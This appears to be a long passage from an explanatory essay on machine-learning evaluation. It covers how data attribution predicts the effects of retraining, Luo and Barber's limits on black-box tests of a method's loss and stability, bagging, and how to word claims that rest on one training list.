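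Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured MAGIC again in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. A resample is more than four times as far from the full list as the 5% removals are, so there is little reason to expect good predictions for CIFAR-10 resamples. When they fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the correlation was above 0.99 at both removal rates, so fine-tuning is a more promising case.

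The method requires smooth training, in which a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the slopes, and many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom often fix this by training normally for a few hundred steps and analysing only what follows, but the influences then omit the effect of the data in those first steps.

The effect of retraining is harder to predict for long training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In an 86-million-parameter model, the values in the backward calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and after 30,518 steps nearly 45% of the influences were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth kept the influences finite, but their correlations with the results of retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, neither distinguishable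 from chance with 12 retrainings per seed. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were 0.86 to 0.99. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, also identify the length of training, along with the learning rate, as a main source of error in related methods.

### When influence depends on the seed

Lee and colleagues found that the ranking of text blocks by influence was barely consistent from one run to another, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 for runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *f-INE* that an example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next.

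An estimate of list variance from one run is too high if influences change with the seed. Suppose each example's influence is the sum of an average over seeds and a part that changes with the seed. List variance depends only on the averages, but the sum of squared influences from one run includes both parts. If influences barely agree between seeds, the estimate could be many times too high. Multiplying each example's influence under one seed by its influence under another, and adding up the products, would remove the excess on average but take twice as much computation.

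Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, predict how removing training data changes the distribution of outputs across seeds. They train systems with several seeds, shift each system by its predicted response to the removal, and compare the outputs before and after the shift. For a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the shifted outputs were closer to those of retrained systems than the original outputs were. In a toy regression, removing one example changed the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread across seeds.

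They also argue that leave-one-out prediction is "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example changes the results far less than changing the seed does. They prove, without assuming a convex loss, that under certain conditions differentiating through a long enough training run gives the inverse-Hessian formula plus a component along flat directions. This may explain why the formula sometimes works in deep networks. But their predictions describe how results vary across seeds after a chosen removal, while the bootstrap concerns how results vary across training lists.

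### Can these methods predict the spread of a test score?

There seems to be no published test of whether any of these methods can predict how much a deep network's test score varies across resamples. The evidence from MAGIC and its successors concerns the effect on single test items of removing small parts of the training data, usually with the seed fixed.

The closest test is *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap in Deep Learning* (Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues, 2021). It trained two small image classifiers, with roughly 93,000 and 123,000 parameters, on 100 bootstrap resamples each. For every test image, it compared the spread of the predicted class probabilities across the retrained networks with an estimate of that spread from the gradients of a single network. The two agreed closely on which predictions varied most, with R² of 0.94 on handwritten digits and 0.90 on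 CIFAR-10, but the gradient estimate was too high on the digits and too low on CIFAR-10.

Nilsen and colleagues chose favourable conditions, training until the gradients were close to zero and never shuffling the examples. They also recorded the test accuracy of the retrained networks. On CIFAR-10, its standard deviation was about 1.0 percentage point when each network had its own initial weights, and 0.45 when all shared the same ones. An estimate of the accuracy's spread would have to match these figures, but their comparison covers only the spread of individual predictions. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) also compares only the spread of individual predictions. It replaces whole-number weights with smoothly varying random ones and reports that the formula nearly matches full retraining.

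Predicting the variance of the outputs' average requires knowing both the variance of each output and whether the outputs rise and fall together when the list changes. A small error that all test items share can affect the average more than a large one that differs from item to item.

The calculation would be simple, because Chen and colleagues show that one backward pass can give the influences on any weighted sum of test items, so the average test loss needs only one pass. They also developed two approximations that need less computation for studying many items separately, but with 50 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 images, the better one reached a correlation of only 0.34. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proposes a scheme that first does about as much computation as training, then quickly predicts what the model would output if any chosen subset of the training data were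 removed. The scheme covers removals, but a bootstrap resample also includes some examples more than once.

Predicting the effect of retraining may save little compute. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that one backward pass takes as much compute as three to five training runs. With the same compute, a researcher could train on three to five resamples, get real scores for any metric, and apply the cheap bootstrap. Nilsen and colleagues' gradient method was about five times faster than 50 retrainings, so it took about as long as ten. A gradient-based variance avoids the large multiplier that comes with few resamples, but this helps only if the approximation is accurate.

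For a linear classifier on stored activations, the formula should work well, but retraining takes only about a second. For a full pretraining run, where a substitute would be most valuable, the backward calculation has so far failed. Fine-tuning is the remaining case, and a direct test there is affordable. A researcher could train on 20 resamples with one seed and compare the standard deviation of the average test loss across runs with the prediction from a single backward pass. At the earlier price of $1 per run, this would cost about $25. With 20 runs, the measured standard deviation would be uncertain by about 16%, which is enough precision to show whether the prediction is wrong by a factor of two.

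## What retraining on one list cannot prove

Predicting the effect of retraining can at best reproduce the results of actual retraining, which has its own limits. Luo and Barber prove some of these limits for what they call black-box tests. In these tests, a researcher may run a method on any data, including resamples, subsets and simulated examples, and may inspect the systems it returns, but may not use any knowledge of how the method works. Cross-validation and the bootstrap procedures described so far are all black-box tests.

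The *error level* of such a test, α, is the highest allowed probability that it passes a method that should fail. Its *power* is the probability that it passes a method that should pass. A test that ignores the data and passes every method 5% of the time has an error level of 5% and a power of 5%, so a useful test needs power well above 5%.

### Judging a method from N examples

Suppose a researcher has N examples in total and wants to show that a method's average loss with training lists of n examples is below some threshold τ. Luo and Barber require the error level to hold for every possible method and every source of data. They prove that the power is then at most about

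α × [(R_max − R) / (R_max − τ)]^(N/n)

R is the method's true average loss, and R_max is the loss of the worst possible system. The exact formula replaces τ with a slightly larger value, but the difference vanishes as N grows. The exponent N/n is the number of separate full-length lists the data could supply, and the number of training runs does not appear.

In their example, two labels are equally common and a perfect rule could always predict them. The researcher wants to show that a method does better than chance, so τ is 0.5, and has only one more data point than the method needs for training, so N = n + 1. The power is then at most about (2 − 2R)α. Even for a method that never makes a mistake, this is only 2α, or 10% if α is 5%.

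The invented junk-mail company has more data, with 2,000 messages for training and 1,000 for testing. Suppose it wants to prove that its method's average accuracy, which is 93%, is above 90%. If every message is clearly junk or clearly not, the worst possible filter is always wrong and R_max is 1. The power is then at most 5.3%, and it would be at most 5.9% even for a perfect method.

A simple test comes close to this limit. The researcher splits the data into batches of n + 1 examples, trains on n of them, scores the system on the last one, and compares the total number of errors with a binomial distribution. The company has enough messages for only one batch. It would train one filter, check one message, and pass the method with probability 5.6% if the filter got that message right. Although this test leaves 999 messages unused, its power is 5.2%, and no amount of resampling could raise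 that above 5.3%.

A similar limit applies to comparisons. If one method is better than another by Δ on average, and the largest possible difference is Δ_max, the limit on the power to show it is roughly α(1 + Δ/Δ_max)^(N/n). For the company's 3,000 messages and a lead of 0.6 percentage points, this is about 5.1%. If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error, Luo and Barber prove that a test of one method's average loss cannot have more power than α, however much data the researcher has.

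A researcher can raise N/n by asking about shorter lists. With 3,000 messages and lists of 100, the exponent is 30, which may be enough. But the result then applies only to filters trained on 100 messages.

### Why more resamples do not help

The proof constructs a second method that the researcher can't tell apart from the first. For the junk-mail company, it works like this:

1. Pick a message that the test will almost certainly never use. One always exists, because there are infinitely many possible messages and the test has to stop after a finite number of runs.
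2. Define an altered method that does exactly what the original does, unless this message is in the training list. If it is, the altered method returns a filter that is always wrong.
3. Change the source so that about one message in 61,000 is this one. About 3.2% of lists of 2,000 messages then contain it, which is enough to raise the altered method's average error from 7% to 10%.
4. Draw the company's 3,000 messages from the changed source. They all miss the harmful message about 95.2% of the time.

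When the 3,000 messages miss it, every resample misses it too, and the altered method returns the same filters as the original in every run. The altered method should fail the test, so the test may pass it at most 5% of the time. The test can therefore pass the original at most 0.05/0.952, or 5.3%, of the time.

Simulated messages would help only if the company happened to guess the harmful one. But with about 183,000 new messages, the company would miss the harmful one only 5% of the time, and the bound would no longer limit the power.

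Cross-validation has the same limitation. Barber concludes in the lecture slides *Evaluating algorithms and model classes* that it gives no assumption-free guarantee about a method's average loss. Cross-validation also has no unbiased estimate of its variance, which is a separate problem.

### Certifying that a method is stable

A single holdout score is more informative about a stable method, so a researcher might first try to show that the method is stable. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) defines a method as stable if removing one training example changes the prediction for a new case by more than a chosen amount with probability at most d. The paper lets the researcher run the method any number of times, and one of the tests it considers runs the method on bootstrap resamples.

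Kim and Barber's limit on power has nearly the same form, again with the amount of data in the exponent. If the researcher has one list of n labelled examples and wants to certify stability at that length, the power is at most α/(1 − d). With α = 0.05 and d = 0.1, this is 5.6%. Two training runs, one with all the examples and one with an example removed, are enough to reach this limit. They call this surprising because one would expect further runs on well-chosen resamples to add information.

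Their proof requires infinitely many possible examples. If there were only a few, a researcher with unlimited computing could try every possible training list. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, therefore add a limit on computing. Let B be the total number of examples used in training, counted over all runs, and let d* be the true rate of unstable predictions. The power is then at most

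α × [(1 − d*) / (1 − d)]^(B/n)

For full-length training runs, B/n is simply the number of runs. The table gives the bound for α = 0.05 and d = 0.1.

| Full-length training runs | Power if d* = 0 | Power if d* = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | at most 5.6% | at most 5.3% |
| 5 | at most 8.5% | at most 6.6% |
| 10 | at most 14% | at most 8.6% |
| 20 | at most 41% | at most 15% |
| 29 | no limit | at most 24% |

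Ten checks give a researcher at most a 14% chance of certifying a method as stable, even if its predictions are never unstable. A method whose predictions are unstable 10% of the time would pass ten independent checks with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. To wrongly certify such a method no more than 5% of the time, the researcher can accept a clean record only about one time in seven. With 29 checks, such a method would have a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the researcher can always accept one. If the researcher tolerates instability in only 1% of predictions, this takes 299 checks.

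Each check compares a system trained with one example to a system trained without it, so 29 checks take 58 training runs. At the earlier prices, the 58 runs would cost about $58 in total if each fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters, and about $87 million if each pretrains one.

The proof of this limit uses an altered method whose bad behaviour depends on the seed instead of the examples. Suppose this method is unstable for 10% of seeds and otherwise identical to the original. Ten runs with different seeds have a 35% chance of including none of the unstable seeds, even if the researcher knows everything about the source of the data. Luo and Barber prove a similar limit for methods that don't use a seed. For long lists, the two limits are nearly the same, provided no single example makes up 20% or more of the source.

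Retraining many times does not remove the limits that come from scarce data. A thousand resamples of one list make B/n equal to 1,000 but add no new data. There are two partial exceptions. If there are few possible labels, as with junk mail, unlabelled examples count towards the amount of data. A company with 2,000 labelled and 56,000 unlabelled messages would have an exponent of 29, although this only loosens the limit and doesn't provide a test that reaches it. If there are also few possible inputs, the researcher can try them all. A form with ten yes-or-no questions has only 1,024 possible sets of answers. Computers store decimal numbers with finite precision, so these also have a finite number of possible values, but Kim and Barber expect the limits to hold in practice because there are far too many values to try.

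Luo and Barber left open how a limited training budget affects the first problem, judging a method's average loss, and there still seems to be no published answer. Their argument about seeds probably applies here too, because a method could also return a terrible system for a small share of seeds. This would give the first formula again, with B/n as the exponent. Ten runs of the junk-mail method would then give a power of at most 6.9%, even with unlimited messages.

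### When assuming stability helps

A researcher who can't prove stability might simply assume it, but the assumption has to be extremely strong to help.

Let β be the average change in the loss on a new example when one training example is removed. For a classifier scored as right or wrong, it is the probability that the removal changes a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. For methods that don't use a seed, Luo and Barber show that

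E|R(f) − Rₙ(A)| ≤ 2nβ

The left side is the average gap between system performance and method performance. The factor n appears because a new list changes all n examples, and the small effects of those changes can add up. With 2,000 training examples, β must be at most one in 400,000 to guarantee an average gap of one percentage point or less. If β is that small, the researcher can judge the method by testing one system.

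Luo and Barber prove that a weaker assumption, that β is at most 2/n (one in 1,000 for this list), leaves the limit on power exactly the same as with no assumption. The altered junk-mail method shows why. It fails completely when its list contains the harmful message, but removing an example matters only if that example is the harmful message, which happens about once in 61,000 times. By this measure, the altered method is about as stable as the original.

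Luo and Barber describe this as a phase transition. If β shrinks faster than 1/n as lists get longer, system and method performance become nearly equal, so estimating one is enough to estimate the other. Earlier work they cite also proves that cross-validation gives valid intervals for long lists under similarly strong conditions. If β shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, or more slowly, the assumption does not help. For any particular list length, the constants in the two results leave a range of β that neither covers, here between one in 400,000 and one in 1,000, but no intermediate rate of shrinking makes the problem partly easier.

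### Bagging as a guarantee of stability

Although a researcher can't certify the stability of an unknown method by running it, bagging can make the method stable. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, prove this for any method whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. For any training list and any new input, removing an example changes the bagged prediction by more than ε for at most a share d of the examples, provided that

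d × ε² ≥ [1 / (4(n − 1))] × [p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability that a particular example appears in a resample, which is about 63% for the ordinary bootstrap. With 2,000 training examples and d = 0.05, ε is 0.066, so for at least 95% of the examples, removing one changes a predicted probability by no more than 6.6 percentage points. If each resample is instead half the list, drawn without replacement, the limit falls to 5.0 points. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (Liang and Barber, 2023) extends the guarantee from one changed example to several.

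These figures are for an average over an unlimited number of systems. With half-length resamples, the theorem needs about 3,500 systems to guarantee that at most 10% of the examples can change a prediction by more than 10 points. That is practical for a linear classifier on stored activations, but rarely for a fine-tuned language model. Soloff and colleagues also prove that, for resamples drawn without replacement, no general guarantee could be much tighter.

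The guarantee doesn't cover the most influential examples, so a single outlier can still have a large effect on a bagged model. Soloff and colleagues consider a method that predicts 1 for any input in its training list and 0 for everything else. With bootstrap resamples, the bagged prediction for an input in the list is about 0.63, and it falls to 0 when that example is removed.

It is also an open question, according to Barber, whether bagging makes a method's average performance testable. With half-length resamples, the guaranteed stability is at the boundary of the phase transition. Combining this guarantee with Luo and Barber's version of the inequality for squared changes limits the typical gap between system and method performance to 50 percentage points, when performance is the average error in the predicted probability. Resamples of 1% of the list would reduce the limit to about 5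 points, but each filter would then train on only 20 messages. Bagged models may be far more stable than these worst-case limits suggest, but a researcher would need another reason to think so.

### How far the limits apply to real methods

The limits are so severe because the test must be valid for every conceivable method, including one that fails because of one message in 61,000. An obvious objection is that nobody uses such a method, and most researchers are willing to make stronger assumptions. Suppose the junk-mail company collects five fresh lists, measures the accuracies of the resulting filters precisely, and gets the earlier figures of 96%, 94%, 89%, 95% and 91%. Using an ordinary t-test, it would conclude that the average is above 90%, with a p-value of about 0.04. An assumption-free test with the same 10,000 training messages would have a power of at most 5.9%.

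The t-test does better because it assumes that accuracies are roughly normally distributed, which rules out a method that works well on 97% of lists and fails on the rest. Five lists can't confirm that assumption, since a method that fails on 3.2% of lists would show no failures in five about 85% of the time. Assuming that a failed filter is no worse than guessing hardly helps, because the same construction with a failed filter that is wrong half the time still limits the power with 3,000 messages to 5.6%. Methods do occasionally fail this way, as in the XLM-RoBERTa runs that learned nothing. Assuming normality is often reasonable, but the researcher has to justify it with experience of the method or knowledge of how it works.

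Someone who knows how a method works can avoid the limits entirely. When a rule predicts by a vote among the three nearest examples, removing an example can affect a prediction only if it is one of those three. With 2,000 examples, the chance is 3 in 2,000. That stability alone is not strong enough to pass the phase transition, but Luo and Barber note that the rule's average loss is fairly easy to estimate because its workings are known. Ridge regression is also provably stable.

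Many current methods combine steps that are well understood with steps that aren't. In their paper on testing stability, Luo and Barber suggest studying methods that use a complex model to compute features and then fit a simple regression to them. A linear classifier on stored activations is one such method, and a researcher can analyse the stability of its regression mathematically. This analysis doesn't work for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the language model itself.

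Kim and Barber prove that their limit remains almost unchanged for methods known to return only linear functions, or even only constants, because the rule for choosing the constant can be arbitrarily complicated. They suggest testing a weaker property, which is whether adding one random example to the list the researcher has would change the result. This property would be enough for some methods of constructing prediction intervals, but they leave open whether it is easier to test.

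When a method performs badly, a researcher may want to know whether the training procedure is at fault or whether no model of that kind could do well. *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) shows that, for very flexible kinds of model, this is impossible to settle without assumptions. For example, with 2,000 training examples and a million normally distributed features, a valid test at the 5% level has at most a 7.2% chance of showing that even the best linear model has an error above zero. A linear model with that many features can fit any 2,000 examples perfectly, even if it predicts new ones badly.

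These results are consistent with bootstrap theory, which guarantees accurate intervals only for long lists and for statistics that change smoothly with the data. Lam's proof for the cheap bootstrap, for instance, fixes one source and one method and lets the list grow. A harmful message that makes up one in 61,000 of the source's messages will then eventually appear in the list, and its effect will show up in the resamples. Luo and Barber instead fix the list's length and consider every source and method that could have produced it. However long the list is, some of those sources contain a harmful example rare enough to be missing from it.

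## Wording a claim that rests on one training list

A researcher who cannot retrain often enough to support a general claim can still make a true claim by narrowing the wording. Suppose a team working on junk mail trains a new method and a baseline on one list and finds a gain of two points. Ferrer and colleagues advise the team to make the claim conditional, writing that the new method gains two points when both methods train on that particular list, and to publish the list so that readers can replicate the result. They advise against writing that the new method gains two points on junk mail. That wording also covers training lists that nobody has tried, and the new method could lose its lead on some of them.

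### Fixed and random factors

Psychologists have argued about the same problem for more than fifty years, using the terms *fixed factor* and *random factor*. A factor is anything that could differ between one run of an experiment and the next, such as the participants. Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, calls a factor fixed if changing it would change the research question, and random if it would not. The training list is a random factor when the question is which method filters junk mail better, because another list of messages would do just as well. It is a fixed factor when the question is which method gets the most out of the CIFAR-10 training images.

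The best-known argument comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Suppose 30 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the researcher tests whether the difference in reading time is consistent across people. A significant result supports a claim about how other people would read these 40 words. If the researcher wants to make a claim about nouns and verbs in general, the words are a sample too, and some of them may be unusually easy or hard. Clark's remedy combines a test across people, F₁, with a test across words, F₂:

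min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ is 8 and F₂ is 5, both exceed the usual significance threshold of about 4, but min F′ is only 3.1. The comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias in BERT followed the same pattern, with seeds in place of people and occupations in place of words.

Ignoring one of the two factors can produce many false findings. In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that the separate tests could, in extreme cases, have at least ten times their intended false-positive rate, which for a test at the 5% level means a false positive at least half the time. But they also found that min F′ was very conservative when words varied little, so allowing for a source of variation that hardly matters can hide real effects.

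Yarkoni simulated 20 experiments on the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Each experiment had 20 new participants and 200 trials per participant. When the analysis ignored differences between people, the intervals were so narrow that each excluded most of the other experiments' estimates, although the true effect was the same in every experiment. A researcher who presents one system's test-set interval as an interval for the method makes the same mistake by ignoring differences between training lists.

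Schuurman (2011), in seminar slides on work by Raaijmakers and others, summarises a reasonable objection to Clark's argument. Experimenters often don't pick their words at random. They match the words in the two conditions, or use every word in both, which greatly reduces the bias in a test across people alone. Training two methods on the same list helps in much the same way, but the list may still suit one method better than the other, and a researcher with only one list can't measure that effect.

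### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

Yarkoni shows that one experiment can lead to claims of very different breadth. The narrowest claim is that reading 40 particular words about cleanliness changed how undergraduates at Plymouth rated six particular moral dilemmas. The broadest is that cleanliness affects moral judgement. Yarkoni thinks researchers should start with the narrow claim and broaden it only as they vary the people, the words and the dilemmas.

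For a trained model there are four natural stopping points:

- A *system claim* is about one trained system and new examples from the same source as the test set.
- A *conditional claim* is about a method that trains on one named list, with any seed.
- A *same-source claim* is about a method that trains on lists drawn in the same way as the one the researcher has.
- A *cross-source claim* is about a method that trains on data from other places, such as another hospital or mail provider.

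The table applies these to the invented example of methods A and B, where A scores 90.6% on the full list and leads B by 0.6 points. The half-widths are for one further run and are calculated from the earlier variances, assuming that the seed changes scores as much on the full list as on the resamples.

| Claim | What has to vary | Half-width for A's accuracy | Half-width for A's lead over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
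| System | test items | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Conditional | test items, seeds | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Same-source | test items, seeds, lists | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Cross-source | all of these, and sources | needs several sources | needs several sources |

To support the conditional claim, the researcher pools the scores as before but keeps the training list fixed and changes only the seed and the test items. A researcher with a single run can support only the system claim.

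If A is a way of training junk-mail filters and the list is a published one called M, suitable sentences for the first three claims would be:

- System: "The released filter classifies 90.6% of messages correctly (95% interval 89.3 to 91.9, from resampling the test set)."
- Conditional: "When it trains on list M, method A classifies 90.6% of messages correctly (89.0 to 92.2 for a further run with a new seed)."
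- Same-source: "When it trains on lists of the same length from the same mailboxes as M, method A classifies 90.6% of messages correctly (88.5 to 92.7 for a further run, from five resamples of M with two seeds each)."

List variance nearly cancels out in the lead over B, so the words "when both methods train on list M" make little practical difference in this example. But the researcher can only learn this by retraining on the resamples, and the two intervals could differ greatly for a method that is sensitive to outliers.

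### Claims about other sources

A same-source claim can be true and still be weak evidence about how a system will perform on data from elsewhere. Ferrer and colleagues describe medical speech datasets in which staff recorded the patients in one room and the healthy volunteers in another. A system can then score well by recognising the room. The test set and every resample come from the same recordings, so the interval won't reveal that the system fails at another clinic. As one check, they suggest training a classifier on only the silent parts of the recordings. If it does better than chance, something about the recording conditions reveals the diagnosis.

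A claim that a result holds across sources needs training lists from several sources, and the sample size is the number of sources. If A's lead over B is 0.6, 1.4, −0.3 and 0.9 points on lists from four mail providers, the average lead is 0.65 points, and a t-interval based on the four values runs from about −0.5 to 1.8. More seeds or resamples for each provider would make the four values more precise, but the sample size would still be four. A fair sentence would be: "Method A led on lists from three of four mail providers, by 0.65 points on average across all four (−0.5 to 1.8 if these four are typical of providers in general)."

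The condition in the brackets matters because researchers usually take the sources they can get. If the four providers are just the ones that agreed to share data, it is safer to report all four results and leave out the interval. The choice of test tasks causes a similar problem. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) shows that choosing different tasks can substantially change how algorithms compare on several sets of benchmarks common in machine learning.

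### Lists that are not random samples

Bootstrapping supports a same-source claim only if the training list resembles a random sample from its source, and many lists don't. Suppose that 20% of all mail is junk, but a curator builds list M from 1,000 junk and 1,000 genuine messages so that both classes are well represented. Like the share of wrong labels, the share of junk barely changes between resamples, so almost no resample will have a share near 20%. The interval describes lists that this curator might have made from similar messages, so it can't be applied to a customer who trains the method on an ordinary inbox.

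Scraped lists have the same weakness in a less obvious form. Someone chose which sites to crawl, on which dates, and which pages to discard, and those choices stay fixed in every resample. Another team trying to build the same dataset would choose differently.

If a program selected the list, the researcher can treat that program as part of the method, run it on fresh raw data and train on the result. The lists then differ as a new user's lists would. If a person selected the list by hand, the researcher can ask a second person to build another from the same instructions. If neither is practical, the researcher can still report the interval but should describe it as showing how much the result varies over resamples of M, without mentioning junk mail in general.

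### When a conditional claim is enough

Ferrer and colleagues accept a fixed training list if everyone who uses the methods will train on the same data. This is true in a competition where the organisers supply the list and forbid any other. It is also roughly true in research on a standard dataset, as long as the question is about that dataset. In these cases, resampling would add variation that no user will encounter.

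The argument is weaker than it looks for standard datasets, because people rarely care about CIFAR-10 for its own sake. They use the results to choose a method for their own images, so the training list is again a random factor. Researchers who have tuned their methods on one list for years may also have settled on methods that happen to suit it.

A system claim is enough when the trained system is the product, unless the developer also recommends the training method to others. For a full pretraining run, developers can usually afford to gather evidence only for a system claim or a conditional one.

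A later researcher can also combine conditional claims into a broader one without training anything. If five teams compare the same two methods, each on its own published list, the researcher can treat the five lists as a sample. This works only if the teams name their lists and those that find no gain publish too.

### What NeurIPS requires

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects any submission without a completed checklist. The 2026 version requires authors to say whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines, they should state which "factors of variability" the error bars capture, such as the train/test split, the initialisation or the overall run. They should also explain how they calculated the error bars and whether these show a standard deviation or a standard error.

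None of this requires authors to vary the training list. A team that trains with five seeds on one list can answer "yes" and say that its error bars cover the seed. It can also answer "no" with a good reason, such as NeurIPS's example of needing too much computation. The question about claims is more relevant to wording, because its guidelines say that claims should reflect how far the results can be expected to generalise. NeurIPS doesn't connect the two questions, but authors can. If the error bars cover only seeds, the claim in the abstract should be conditional on the list.

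*Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) reports that the 2021 NeurIPS checklist had a single question about error bars, which mentioned the random seed. NeurIPS added statistical significance to the guidelines in 2023 and most of the current detail in 2024. Recht considers the original question reasonable, since some training procedures give stable results and others vary wildly, but sees no evidence that the longer rules improve papers. Recht also finds it odd that authors must disclose a normal approximation but don't have to release their code.

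The lack of evidence is a fair criticism of the rules as a whole, but a weaker one of the advice to name the factors. Following that advice takes one sentence and prevents readers from mistaking an interval over seeds for an interval over training lists. The only mandate Recht supports in *Metascience of pull requests* (2025) is stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. Those norms would include publishing the training list, which a reader needs to check a conditional claim. NeurIPS encourages authors to release their data but doesn't require it.

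There seems to be no survey of how many papers name the training list in their claims, or have error bars that account for variation between training lists. Hardly any of the Hugging Face pages surveyed gave results from more than one training run, which suggests that the share is tiny for fine-tuned models, though it may be higher for research papers.

### Rewording a recent claim

In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) study language models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Such models are usually fine-tuned only on the masked words. Zhang and colleagues also corrupt some of the visible words and train the model to recognise them as wrong. They state in the abstract that, "under matched compute and data", models trained the usual way are much worse at finding and correcting errors than models trained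 with their method.

In the main comparison, both methods fine-tuned the same model, Open-dCoder-0.5B, for 2,000 steps on the same collection of programming examples, Nemotron-SFT-Code. Neither method could therefore have done better because it had better examples. On one set of test programs, the new method separated right from wrong words more clearly in 14 of 15 combinations of error type and number of errors. All 15 combinations used the same fine-tuning dataset, so they don't show whether the new method would also do better with another.

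A conditional version would be: "When we fine-tune Open-dCoder-0.5B for 2,000 steps on Nemotron-SFT-Code, training on corrupted visible words produces much more of this ability than the usual method does." It should also give the number of seeds. If 2,000 steps cover only part of the dataset, the claim would also need a published list of the examples used, because the dataset's name doesn't identify the training list.

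The rest of the abstract is more careful. Zhang and colleagues state which model sizes they tested and acknowledge that at eight billion parameters, neither method improved on the original model at writing from scratch. They specify the models and tasks but not the training data. The model is small enough that they could fine-tune it on several resamples, which could support a broader claim.

### A claim that mostly matches its evidence

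Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, ask whether a language model does better on a benchmark when its training text uses words with similar frequencies. They measure the match as

−Σ Q(w) log P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of word w in the benchmark and P(w) is its share in the training text. A lower value means a closer match.

One study trained models from scratch on text from four web collections. For three of the collections, it drew five random subsets of 8.5 billion tokens each and trained a separate model on every subset. These subsets are better than bootstrap resamples for a same-source claim because they overlap less. Each collection supplied at least 60 billion tokens for another experiment, so two random subsets share at most about 14% of their text on average, compared with 63% for two resamples. Subsets of the same collection gave similar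 accuracies, so which subset a model was trained on mattered little.

The comparison between collections is weaker. For Kim and colleagues' largest model, the word match correctly predicted how three collections would rank on all eight benchmarks shown. But three collections can rank in only six orders, and all eight benchmarks tested the same three, so this is much less evidence than eight independent successes would be. The collections also differ in genre and in how people selected the text, so Kim and colleagues call the relationship "associational".

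To test it more directly, they ranked the documents within a single collection by how much each one improved the match to seven chosen benchmarks. They then trained on the best 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the documents, or on all of them, using the same amount of text and three seeds each time. In one collection, DCLM, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose each time the share shrank, by about 14 points per bit of improvement in the match. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. They say this result holds "within one source corpus and at a fixed token budget", which makes it a conditional claim in the sense used here. Only the last sentence of the abstract drops the condition and refers to pre-training corpora in general, which is a broader claim than four web collections can support.
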